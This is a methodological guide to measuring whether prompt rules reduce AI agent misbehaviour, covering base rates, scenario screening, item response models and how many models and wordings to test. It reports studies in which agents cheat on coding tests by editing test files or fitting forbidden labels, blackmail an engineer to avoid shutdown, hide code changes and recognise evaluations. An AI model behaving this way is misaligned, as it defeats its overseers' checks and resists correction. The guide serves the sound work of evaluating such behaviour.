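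α + uⱼ + a × (β + vⱼ),

where a is 1 in the arm with the intervention and 0 in the other. The term uⱼ shifts the scenario's base rate, and vⱼ shifts the effect in that scenario. Even if vⱼ is always zero, the effect in percentage points will vary. A fall of 1 in the log-odds takes a base rate of 50% down to 27%, but a base rate of 5% only to 2%.

If the effect of file length varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, a comparison of two lengths on five tasks could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 17 points, however many runs each task had. Using 50 tasks, with one run per task in each condition, would lower that limit to about 4 points. Run-to-run variance would then determine the minimum detectable effect, which more runs could lower.

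## Choosing scenarios of useful difficulty

A prompt can only reduce misbehaviour in scenarios where the agent misbehaves without it. If the agent never misbehaves in the control arm, no number of runs will show that the prompt works. If it always misbehaves there, only a prompt with a strong effect will make a visible difference. Researchers therefore need to know a scenario's base rate of misbehaviour before they spend their budget on it.

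### Hard tasks and easy shortcuts

The base rate of cheating depends on how hard the task is to do honestly and on how easy and attractive the forbidden shortcut is. Distinguishing these factors helps because a harder task can either increase or decrease cheating.

In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), eight models attempted 20 coding tasks three times each. When a task was at the edge of what the models could solve, more of them tended to try cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, small models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning cheated less on hard programming problems than on easier ones, which the paper attributes to the cheat itself being harder to carry out.

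The three task families in BAITBENCH differ in both respects.

| Task family | Honest work | Shortcut | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | Learn a real signal | Look up the entity's offset | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Learn a real signal | Copy the target of a near copy | 72.5% |
| No signal | Nothing to learn | Fit the public labels | 16.3% |

Cheating also fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000, although this pattern did not hold for entity overlap. Prasad and colleagues suggest this is because an honest signal is easier to fit in a larger dataset. That can't explain any fall on the no-signal tasks, but more data makes the shortcut harder on those tasks. For example, an agent that tries 50 sets of random guesses and keeps the best will score about 75% on a public test set of 20 rows, but only about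 51% on one of 20,000.

If the honest task is too hard, an agent may never reach the point where it could misbehave. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, the best agents fully completed only 3.8% of 106 office workflows. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 small Python tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each task has five tests, one of which contradicts the written specification. The function is easy to write, but an agent can pass every test only by editing the test file or adding a special case for the contradictory test.

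### Floors and ceilings

A scenario is at the floor if the agent almost never misbehaves in it, and at the ceiling if it almost always does. To see how this affects an experiment, suppose a prompt halves the odds of misbehaviour, which are p/(1 − p) for a rate p. At a base rate of 50% the odds are 1, and halving them gives 0.5, which is a rate of 33%. The last column uses the formula for comparing two rates.

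| Base rate | Rate with the odds halved | Fall in points | Runs per arm (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 4,700 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 960 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 | 260 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 133 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 170 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 510 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 2,400 |

Detecting the same prompt's effect takes about seven times as many runs at a base rate of 5% as at 50%. The table isn't symmetric around 50% because a reduction moves high rates towards 50%, where a given change in the odds changes the rate most, and moves low rates away from it. For an intervention that should reduce misbehaviour, a base rate slightly above 50% is best, and anything from 20% to 90% is workable.

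An average base rate near 50% doesn't guarantee that the scenarios are useful. Suppose half of them have a base rate of 95% and half have 5%. A prompt that halves the odds in every scenario lowers the average only from 50% to 46.5%. Detecting that takes about 670 runs per arm, even if every scenario gets the same number of runs and the analysis accounts for differences between scenarios.

Prasad and colleagues encountered a floor effect in their pilot work. They began with autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent tries to improve a small language model by repeatedly editing and rerunning its training. They ran it with Claude Code, Codex and three other agents, and none cheated. They then told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results, cut the computing budget and set targets that no agent could reach, but still saw no clear cheating. No mitigation could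 have shown a benefit in this setup, so they moved to other tasks. One explanation they give is that autoresearch is open-ended, so an agent always has another legitimate change to try. They don't report how many runs they made, so the result puts no useful upper bound on the cheating rate.

The same scenarios can be at the floor for one model and at the ceiling for another. On Ozer and Nti's 20 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. One of two models added later cheated every time.

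This floor weakens the study's test of whether agents cheat less when the prompt tells them that a human auditor will review every change. The effect was not significant after correction for multiple testing. But 240 of the 600 runs came from the two Claude models, which had no cheating to reduce, so an average over all five models would show only 60% of any effect among the other three. The floor did not hinder the test of whether pressure increases cheating. The Claude models didn't cheat in any of their 160 runs under pressure, which puts an upper bound of about 1.9% on their average rate in these tasks.

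When a model cheats in almost every run, a ceiling effect can hide a moderate reduction in its tendency to cheat, but not a large one. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and none of the 280 new runs involved cheating, including 40 by the model that had always cheated before. This result also suggests that unclear instructions caused some of the original cheating. The first prompt said to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

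Two of BAITBENCH's task families, entity-overlap and near-duplicate, are also at the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in at least 59 of 60 runs in each of them, according to either judge. The validity rule reduced its cheating by 5.6 points overall, or 5 runs in 90. Those two families could account for at most 1.5 of the 5 runs (averaging the two judges), even if every run without cheating occurred under the rule. The rest of the reduction must come from the no-signal tasks, where the rate fell by at least 12 points. This estimate comes from 30 runs per arm, in the family where the judges disagreed most, but it shows how scenarios at the ceiling can dilute an average.

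### Percentage points or odds

In the table above, the effect of a single prompt ranges from 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The choice of scale can also change which of two prompts looks better. Suppose one warning lowers cheating from 50% to 40% and another, in different scenarios, lowers it from 10% to 4%. The first has the larger effect in percentage points (10 against 6), but the second cuts the odds of cheating by more (62% against 33%).

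A large percentage rise in the odds of a behaviour can affect few runs if the behaviour is rare. Ozer and Nti also gave models written dilemmas and found that each step of added pressure raised the odds of choosing a shortcut by 40%. Models told to assume human impulses chose a shortcut in 64 of 700 dilemmas, and a 40% rise in the odds from that rate adds about 3 percentage points. Models answering as themselves chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas, and the same rise adds less than 0.1 points.

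Percentage points are the better scale for deciding whether to use a prompt, because they show how many incidents it prevents. Odds are more useful for predicting its effect at another base rate, provided that the prompt changes the odds by about the same factor at every base rate. An experiment with scenarios at several base rates can check this, but it has to compare rates within each scenario, because averaging across scenarios can understate the change in odds. In the example with half the scenarios at 95% and half at 5%, the prompt halves the odds in every scenario, but the odds calculated from the two average rates fall by only 13%. A report should state the rates in both arms so that readers can calculate either measure, and the researcher should choose the main measure before seeing the data.

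### Screening candidate scenarios

A researcher can find useful scenarios by running only the base arm first.

1. Draw candidates from a described source and run each about ten times without the intervention, using the model version that the experiment will test.
2. Read transcripts from scenarios at both extremes to find out why they are there.
3. Rework or discard scenarios outside a range fixed in advance, such as 2 to 8 cases of misbehaviour in ten runs. Screen the reworked ones again.
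4. Sort the remaining scenarios into groups with low, middle and high base rates, and draw some at random from each group.
5. Collect fresh runs in both arms, interleaved, and leave the screening runs out of the analysis.

With the range in step 3, a scenario passes 98% of the time if its true rate is 50%, 62% of the time if it is 20%, and 9% of the time if it is 5%.

Reading the transcripts can show whether an extreme rate has a trivial cause. If the rate is near zero, the agent may not have found the shortcut, or may have got stuck long before it. The scorer may be counting legitimate work if the rate is near 100%. On a task about a broken build system in *Coding or Cheating?*, every model triggered one warning sign by inspecting the build configuration. The paper concludes that this was ordinary engineering, because it is part of the repair.

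Reworking a scenario doesn't always make shortcuts more common. In a pilot of their written dilemmas, Ozer and Nti saw only 2 shortcuts in 136 answers, so they replaced the shortcuts with more ambiguous ones. Models answering as themselves still chose a shortcut only once in 700 answers. A questionnaire also can't replace runs of the real task, since GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut in the dilemmas but took one in 86% of the coding runs.

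Sometimes a finer outcome measure is the better remedy. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 tie at 3.8% of tasks completed but score 43.9% and 37.0% for partial progress. On BAITBENCH's no-signal tasks, agents often read the forbidden labels, which the judges did not count as cheating unless it affected the submitted solution. Counting any use of the labels would have raised the base rate but measured a different behaviour, so the researcher has to decide beforehand whether that behaviour matters.

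*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar filter to shorten benchmarks, keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% across a pool of agents. A task that half of the agents always solve and the other half never solve would pass this filter, but it would be useless for testing a prompt on any one of them. According to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), choosing only the most informative tasks tends to select tasks that are overly hard and similar to one another, so the paper's method first divides the tasks by difficulty.

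### Why the screening runs can't be reused

Using the screening runs as the base arm and adding runs only for the intervention saves money, but it makes useless prompts look effective. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidate scenarios have a true base rate of 5% and ten have a rate of 50%. About 18 pass the screen, including eight low-rate scenarios in which the agent happened to cheat at least twice in ten runs. These 18 have an average rate of 37% in the screening runs, but their true average is 30%. If the researcher now runs them with a prompt that has no effect, cheating appears to fall by 7 points.

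This is regression to the mean. Scenarios chosen because of a lucky or unlucky sample return to their usual rates when the agent runs them again. Fresh runs in both arms remove the bias because chance then affects both arms equally. It's even more misleading to use a pilot of both arms to choose the scenarios in which the prompt seemed to work, and then count the pilot runs as evidence that it works.

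Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured the same kind of bias in safety benchmarks. They split their models in half and used one half to find the 25 questions that best separated safer models from less safe ones. In the other half, these questions kept 28% of their apparent power to separate models on one benchmark and 38% on another. Statistical methods that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

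Screening also limits the result to scenarios like those that passed. If a prompt halves the odds of cheating in every scenario, it lowers the cheating rate by an average of 10.4 percentage points in the 18 scenarios that passed, but by only 3.9 points across all 100 candidates. Researchers should therefore report how many candidates they discarded and why.

The researcher can estimate the effect for the whole list by including a random sample of the discarded scenarios and weighting the kept and discarded groups by their shares of the candidates. A prompt can't reduce the rate of a behaviour by more than the base rate, so scenarios at the floor can add little to the benefit. But the prompt could still make the behaviour more common in them, and only new runs with the prompt can show whether it does.

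### Item response models

When several agents attempt the same scenarios, the researcher can estimate how readily each agent misbehaves and how strongly each scenario resists misbehaviour on a common scale. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, provides the usual model. For misbehaviour it can be written as

P(misbehaves) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the agent's propensity, b is the scenario's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the agent misbehaves half the time. A run's information about θ is a² × P(1 − P), which is highest at a rate of 50% and falls towards zero at the floor and the ceiling. The simpler Rasch model gives every scenario the same discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers this inappropriate for safety benchmarks,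 because their questions differ too much in how sharply they separate models.

Under the Rasch model, a prompt intervention that shifts θ by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by the same factor in every scenario. When the discrimination a is 1, lowering θ by 0.69 halves the odds. If discrimination varies across scenarios, the same shift changes the odds more in scenarios with higher a.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, uses the model to measure ordinary ability. Each agent attempted 250 tasks four times. The fitted model predicts that even the strongest agent will solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time (95% interval 48 to 78 tasks). In a prompt experiment, such a model can help researchers choose suitable scenarios for a new agent after only a few runs. If only one agent has been tested, the model gives no information beyond each scenario's base rate. It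 also needs prior assumptions to estimate the difficulty of a scenario where every agent always or never misbehaves.

The model assumes that a single trait ranks agents in the same order in every scenario, and that scenarios keep the same order of difficulty for every agent. These assumptions often fail for propensity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models to eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance between language models, while three explained 77%. In BAITBENCH, Gemini 3 Flash cheated more on the near-duplicate tasks than on the entity-overlap tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reverse. A model with one trait and one difficulty per scenario can't reproduce that pattern.

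The estimated difficulty may also reflect much more than temptation. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that for ordinary tasks it can reflect feasibility, strictness, familiarity and noise. For misconduct, it would also depend on whether the agent noticed the shortcut and could carry it out. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) limited this problem by writing easy multiple-choice questions, so that answers would depend more on propensity than on ability.

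They also object that the standard curve can only rise or only fall as a propensity increases, whereas too much or too little of it can cause failure. For example, an agent choosing between bets can be too reckless or too cautious. Their alternative multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only within a certain range of the propensity. The objection is strongest when the outcome is task success. If the outcome is the misconduct itself, it's reasonable to assume that a stronger propensity produces more of it.

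A good fit doesn't prove that agents have a stable disposition. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) concludes that much of what questionnaires seem to reveal about models' personalities is response bias, such as a tendency to agree with both a statement and its opposite. It's safer to treat θ as a summary of behaviour in these scenarios under this prompt.

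### Scenarios that stop working

A set of scenarios that suits one model can be useless for its successor. In one well-known set, agents learn that an engineer plans to shut them down, and they have the means to blackmail him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time, but the rate has been zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Since that rate can't fall any further, the scenarios can no longer show whether a prompt reduces blackmail in these newer models.

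Despite the change, newer models may still misbehave in other scenarios. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of the same kind, but still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Models may also recognise the test. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card in which Anthropic declines to publish full results for the old scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the suite contained only variants of three basic situations.

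A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a search for new failures in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records or hid a change to the code. The base rates in these scenarios will probably also leave the useful range as models change, so researchers should screen again for each model version and keep some scenarios unpublished. If the scenarios are generated, researchers can adjust a setting, such as the size of the dataset, until the base rate returns to a useful range. But the adjusted scenarios are a new population, so a change in the prompt effect may come from the scenarios as well as from the model.

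## How many models, model versions and wordings are needed

A prompt that changes the behaviour of one agent may have no effect on another. In the main BAITBENCH study, Prasad and colleagues found that the validity rule lowered cheating by 6.2 points on average, but the effect differed greatly across the seven agents they tested.

| Agent | Reduction in cheating (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
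| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 15.6 to 33.3 | < 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9 | 2.8 to 15.0 | 0.011 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 0.0 to 16.1 | 0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 to 10.6 | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0 | −2.2 to 12.2 | 0.264 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0 | −5.7 to 5.7 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −8.3 | −17.2 to 0.6 | 0.099 |

These figures come from matched runs. Two of Kimi's runs under the rule have no match, and including them changes Kimi's figure from zero to an increase of 0.6 points.

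Only two of the seven effects are significant on their own, and Sonnet's would not survive a correction for seven tests. The paper points out that DeepSeek cheated more under the rule, but chance could explain the increase. Taken together, though, the seven effects differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. If the rule had the same effect on every agent, estimates this precise would differ this widely in fewer than one experiment in a thousand.

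### Two intervals for the same average

The published interval for the average effect, 2.95 to 9.54 points, treats the list of agents as fixed. It is the right interval for anyone who uses these seven agents, and for them the average effect is clearly above zero.

A claim about agents in general treats the seven as a sample, so the data are the seven effects in the table. Their mean is 6.2 points and their standard deviation is 9.9. The standard error of the mean is therefore 9.9/√7, or 3.8 points. With seven observations the t distribution replaces 1.96 with 2.45, which gives an interval of

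6.2 ± 2.45 × 3.8, or about −3 to 15 points (p = 0.15).

The study therefore doesn't show that the rule reduces cheating in agents generally. More than half of the average comes from GPT-5.4, and the mean for the other six models is 3.2 points.

More runs on the same agents would barely narrow this interval. Random error in each agent's estimate accounts for only about 14% of the variance between the seven effects. The rest is real variation between agents, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With seven agents, the design could detect an average effect of about 13 points or more. Detecting an average effect of 6 points would take about 24 agents with the same 90 datasets each, or 21 with unlimited datasets.

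The range is wider for a single new agent than for the average. If effects in other agents vary as much as in these seven, the rule's effect on an eighth could plausibly be anywhere from an 18-point increase to a 30-point reduction. A developer who wants to know whether the rule works on a particular agent has to test that agent.

One agent can also determine whether a pooled result is an increase or a decrease. In the later test of the reflection step, the whole increase in cheating came from Kimi. The combined count for the other three agents fell from 30 to 28 of 54.

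### Models are not a random sample

The second interval has no literal justification here, because its formula assumes independent draws from a population of models. Researchers choose the best-known models from the few dozen available instead of drawing them at random, and the population that matters most includes models that don't exist yet.

It's true that the seven agents aren't a random sample, but that gives even less reason to expect their average to hold for other agents. A researcher can avoid the problem by treating the agents as fixed, which means naming them, reporting each effect separately and making no claim about agents in general. A researcher who wants to generalise can use the wider interval as a minimum test. If the conclusion depends on which of the tested agents are included, it is unlikely to hold for untested ones.

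Related models make the problem worse because models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may respond similarly to a prompt. The seven BAITBENCH agents come from five developers, and the two pairs that share a developer have similar effects (8.9 and 5.6 points for the Claude models, 7.8 and 5.0 for the Gemini models), though two pairs are too few to prove a pattern. Averaging within each developer leaves five effects, with a mean of 6.0 points and an interval from −9 to 21.

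The design effect gives a rough estimate of how many independent models would carry as much information as a set of related ones. For k related models whose prompt effects have a correlation of r, the estimate is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), so four models with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent models. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on coding problems, and four of them belong to the Llama family or derive from it. For a claim about language models in general, its sample is closer to two independent models than to five.

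Scaffolds complicate this further, because an agent is a model together with its scaffold. In BAITBENCH, the rule had by far the largest effect on GPT-5.4, which was also the only agent that ran in Codex. Prasad and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a shared scaffold, OpenCode, and found no significant change in how often they cheated (one rate rose by 4.7 points and the other fell by 4.2). But that comparison covers only the overall rate of cheating, so it doesn't show whether the rule would have worked as well on GPT-5.4 outside Codex.

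### What it costs to compare models

When a prompt's effect depends on the model, statisticians call this an interaction between prompt and model. Measuring an interaction takes far more data than measuring the prompt's effect.

Suppose a researcher has T runs, divided equally between two models and two arms, and every run has variance σ². To estimate the average prompt effect, the researcher compares two arms of T/2 runs each, so the variance is

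σ²/(T/2) + σ²/(T/2) = 4σ²/T.

The effect in one model is estimated from half as many runs as the average effect, so its variance is 8σ²/T. The variance of the difference between the two models' effects is the sum of two such variances, 16σ²/T. That is four times the variance of the average effect, so the standard error of the difference is twice as large.

Detecting a difference between two models in a prompt's effect takes four times as many runs as detecting the average effect, if the difference is as large as that average. If the difference is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many. For example, detecting an average fall from 50% to 40% takes about 770 independent runs in total. Detecting that the effect is 10 points larger in one model than in the other takes about 3,100, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 12,300.

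Researchers often compare p-values between models instead of testing whether the effects differ. In BAITBENCH, the rule had a significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.011) but not on Claude Opus 4.6 (p = 0.087), yet the data contain almost no evidence that the two models respond differently. Their effects differ by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 1,050 datasets per model instead of 90. The effects on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet differ by 15.5 points, with a standard error of 5.5, and that difference is significant (p = 0.005).

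### From single cells to pooled results

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied whether one agent can talk another into a bad decision, and worked out what their design could detect at each level of detail. In three of their environments, agent A asks agent B to approve something that B's guidelines give it grounds to reject, such as a proposal that breaks data-protection rules. The prompt intervention instructs agent A to use persuasion, deception or coercion. Six models played agent A and three played agent B, and each of the 18 pairs had 100 runs per arm in each scenario.

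| Level of the estimate | Runs in the comparison | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of models, one scenario | 200 | 24 to 25 points |
| One pair, two scenarios | 400 | 17 points |
| One pair, three scenarios | 600 | 13 to 14 points |
| All 18 pairs, one scenario | 3,600 | 6 to 7 points |
| All 18 pairs, three scenarios | 10,800 | 4 points |
| All 18 pairs, six scenarios in three environments | 21,600 | 2 points |

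The larger samples account for most of the improvement. The rest comes from the correction for multiple tests, which is much stricter for 216 individual cells than for three pooled effects. Without that correction, an experiment on a pair of models with three scenarios could detect an effect of about 8 points.

The 2 and 4 points in the bottom rows apply to the average over these models and scenarios, because the analysis treats both as fixed. In the data-protection environment, telling agent A to persuade raised the approval rate by an average of 16 points across three reviewer models. The average increase was 28 points with GPT-5.4 Mini and 23 points with Gemma 4 31B, but approvals fell by 3 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If we treat those three reviewers as a sample, the interval for the average effect on reviewers in general is −26 to 58 points.

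Part of the increase may also be unrelated to persuasion. Runs in the control arm ended at agent B's first decision, but runs with the instruction continued after a rejection, which gave B more chances to approve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include this difference.

### Model versions

Experience with one version of a model is only a guide to how the next will respond. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text games such as Wordle together with a simulated file system, and planted ways to cheat that software can detect. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex opened a hidden file with the solution in 23.6% of its runs, and the later GPT-5.4 never did. In games with a planted bug, the cheating rates were 40% for GPT-5-Codex (10 of 25 runs) and 28% for GPT-5.4 (7 of 25), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

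This comparison, like the one between older and newer Claude models in the blackmail scenarios, is of base rates of misbehaviour. It doesn't show whether a rule that works on one version still works on the next when both misbehave. That requires testing both versions with and without the rule, which neither Roth and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues did.

A new model version can come out before an experiment is finished. Smith and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in their first four environments and Opus 4.7 in the fifth, because each was the current release when they ran it. If Opus behaves differently in the fifth environment, the version or the environment could equally explain the difference. Prasad and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, while Ozer and Nti, writing in the same year, tested Opus 5.5. A measured effect remains evidence about the version tested, but once the provider switches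 to a new version, it is only a prediction about how that version will behave.

Requesting a dated release fixes the model version for as long as the provider serves it. Open-weight models protect best against version changes because the researcher can keep a copy of the weights. Deaconu and colleagues studied only open-weight models, partly for reproducibility, which excluded the commercial models that many developers use.

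When a provider offers no dated release, researchers can rerun a small fixed set of scenarios at intervals to catch a silent update. This check detects only large changes. Even detecting a fall in the base rate from 50% to 25% takes about 55 independent runs each time.

### Re-testing a claim on a new version

A team that relies on a prompt should plan the re-test when it runs the first experiment, because the re-test will need materials that are hard to reconstruct later.

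1. Archive both prompts, the scenarios, the scaffold, the scoring instructions and every transcript, along with the exact version of the model that produced them.
2. When a new version appears, run only the control arm on a random selection of the scenarios, to check that the base rate is still in a useful range.
3. Decide which question matters. "Does the rule still work?" needs about as many runs as the original experiment. "Does it work as well as before?" is an interaction and needs several times as many.
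4. Run both arms on the new version. If the old version is still available and the question is about change, run both arms on it again too, with all four conditions interleaved.
5. Score old and new transcripts with the same scorer, since an updated judge could produce an apparent change in behaviour.
6. Report the effect in the new version with its interval, and report the change between versions separately.

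The precision of the original data limits what a later comparison can detect. The standard error for the rule's effect on GPT-5.4 was about 4.5 points. If a team repeated the same 90 pairs of runs on a successor with equal precision, the smallest change in the effect it could detect would be about 18 points. Unlimited runs on the successor would lower this only to about 13 points, because the error in the old estimate would remain. Step 4 avoids that limit, but only while the provider still serves the old version.

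A team with a limited budget will usually do better to test whether the rule still works. If the team needs a reduction of at least 10 points, it can check whether the new interval lies above 10, without using the old result.

### Why one wording is not enough

Claims about prompts are usually general, such as "warnings reduce cheating" or "pressure makes agents careless". But an experiment tests particular sentences, and two sentences with the same purpose can have very different effects. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a direct ban on training with the public labels sharply reduced exploitation, but a softer reminder had no significant effect. A researcher who had tested only one of these wordings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

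Deaconu and colleagues tested ideas from organisational psychology, mostly using one wording for each. They wrote prompts for seven tactics that people use to influence colleagues, including flattery, appeals to friendship and pressure. They placed each prompt before 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 485 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. They collected about 180,000 responses, including a neutral control and repeated runs, but their significance tests used only the first run in each condition. These were single model responses rather than agent runs, but the same question about wording applies.

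Pressure was the only tactic with two wordings. Both reduced the share of correct solutions on LiveCodeBench compared with the neutral prompt (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03), and both led to more security warnings. However, the two prompts differ only in a clause about whether the user will watch the model as it works or review the work afterwards. The order to complete the task and the threat of "very negative consequences" are identical. The agreement between them is therefore little evidence that other forms of pressure, such as a tight deadline or a disappointed customer, would have the same effects.

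On SWE-bench Verified, the pressure tactics had no significant effect on correctness (p = 0.45). The effect of pressure may depend on the task, but this result can't establish that, because many responses were unusable whatever the prompt, which left less room for a difference to appear. The weakest model produced valid Python code in 28% of its responses, and the best model in 57%.

### How many wordings to sample

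The table shows the smallest effect an experiment can detect for a claim about an idea, calculated with the t distribution and assuming unlimited runs of every wording.

| Number of wordings | Effect varies between wordings by 5 points (SD) | By 10 points (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 points | 33 points |
| 5 | 8 points | 17 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 3 points | 7 points |

Three wordings are much better than one because they can reveal that a result depends on phrasing, but they support only claims about large effects. Ten is a sensible minimum when the claim is about the idea behind the wordings. Wordings are also the easiest part of the experiment to expand. A new scenario may take days to build and a new model needs its own set of runs, but a new wording takes minutes to write, and the researcher can divide the planned runs among the wordings instead of adding more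 runs.

Roth and colleagues used three paraphrases of each prompt and drew one at random for every run. The prompts varied in two ways, from stating only the rules of the game to forbidding hacks outright, and from a plain request to win to a threat that the model would be replaced if it lost, with six levels in all. Each of five models played each of three games ten times per level, which gives 30 runs per model and 150 runs in total at each level.

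Cheating fell in all five models as the rules became stricter, although it never disappeared. The pattern is consistent, but a sign test, which counts only the direction of each effect, gives p = 0.06 when the models are treated as a sample. The threats made little difference, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less under them. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but it may also be noise. At cheating rates near 50%, 30 runs per level can detect a difference of about 36 percentage points in one model, and 150 runs per level can detect about 16 points across all five together, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pressure.

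If each of 150 runs uses one of three paraphrases drawn at random, the average covers all three, but the experiment has still tested only three wordings. An analysis that counts only runs leaves out the uncertainty about how a fourth would perform. One way to include that uncertainty is to draw a wording for each scenario independently from a large pool and use it in all of that scenario's runs in the intervention arm. The differences between the arms then vary with both the scenario and the wording, so the ordinary standard error across scenarios covers both. However, this design can't show which wording is best.

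The pool of wordings has to represent the idea being tested. Several people can write sentences independently from the same short brief, and others who don't know the results can check that each sentence expresses the idea. A language model can produce paraphrases quickly, but they may be too similar to one another or change the strength of the instruction. The researcher should finalize the list before the first run and keep every sentence in the analysis, including those that turn out not to work.

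Small samples can make models look far more sensitive to wording than they are. Suppose a researcher runs a prompt 20 times and each of 26 paraphrases four times, in a scenario where the agent misbehaves half the time. Even if the wording has no effect, a paraphrase's misbehaviour rate will differ from the original's by 22 percentage points on average. To measure sensitivity to wording, the researcher has to compare the variation between paraphrases with the variation between groups of four runs of the same prompt.

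### Neutral text as a control

Adding a rule to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, moves the rest of the text and may draw the agent's attention to something it would have overlooked. A comparison with the unchanged prompt measures the combined effect of these changes. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to add the rule, but it can't show that the rule's meaning caused the effect.

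The neutral prompt in the study by Deaconu and colleagues was one 8-word sentence, whereas the first pressure prompt for LiveCodeBench had 55 words. The extra text could therefore explain the lower correctness. The study's other tactics provide a partial check, because those prompts were also long and none significantly reduced correctness. The evidence is better for security warnings, where length alone is an unlikely explanation because a 45-word offer of credit and recognition led to significantly fewer warnings than either pressure prompt.

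A third arm, with neutral text of the same length in the same place, tests whether a rule works because of what it says or because it adds text to the prompt. For the rule "Do not edit the test files", the neutral text might be "The test files are in Python", which also mentions the test files but forbids nothing. If cheating falls with the rule and not with the neutral text, the prohibition is reducing it. If cheating falls equally with both, any additional sentence may be enough. The third arm increases the number of runs by half, and it needs several neutral sentences for the same reason that the rule needs several wordings.

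The topic of the neutral text matters as much as its length. The validity rule in BAITBENCH names two of the three planted shortcuts, duplication and entity overlap, so an agent that hadn't noticed them might learn of them from the rule. This could explain DeepSeek's increase in cheating, if the increase is real. Prasad and colleagues had no arm that mentioned the shortcuts without forbidding them, so their data can't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the prohibition.

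### What each claim requires

The numbers of agents and wordings in this table come from the examples above, and a pilot may justify others.

| Claim | Models and versions | Wordings | Scenarios | What counts as the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sentence works on this version in these scenarios | One pinned version | The sentence itself | The fixed list | Runs |
| This sentence works on this version for tasks of this kind | One pinned version | The sentence itself | Many, from a described source | Scenarios |
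| The idea behind the sentence works on this version | One pinned version | Ten or more, plus neutral text to isolate the meaning | Many | Wordings and scenarios |
| This sentence works on each of these models | Every model on the list, with separate results | The sentence itself | Many | Scenarios, for each model |
| It works better on one model than on another | Both models, with at least four times the data for the average effect if the difference is no larger than that effect | The sentence itself | Many, the same for both | Scenarios |
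| It works on agents in general | About 20 or more, from as many developers as possible | The sentence itself, or ten or more for the idea | Many | Agents, or developers if related models respond alike |
| It still works on the new version | The new version, in both arms | The same as before | The same as before, if the base rate still allows it | The same as in the original claim |

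## Building a stress test on realistic software tasks

A stress test deliberately gives an agent a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. On software tasks, the reason is often a test suite that the agent can't pass honestly, and the opportunity is access to the files that determine whether it passes. The researcher chooses the tasks first, then the pressure, the prompts and the order of the runs, and adding more runs can't correct a mistake in the early choices.

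### Choosing repositories and tasks

Coding benchmarks supply real issues with working environments and tests, which saves most of the work of building a scenario. However, they contain fewer independent cases than issues. The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 Python repositories, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Sixty scenarios from 30 repositories would support a claim about software tasks in general better than 60 from three.

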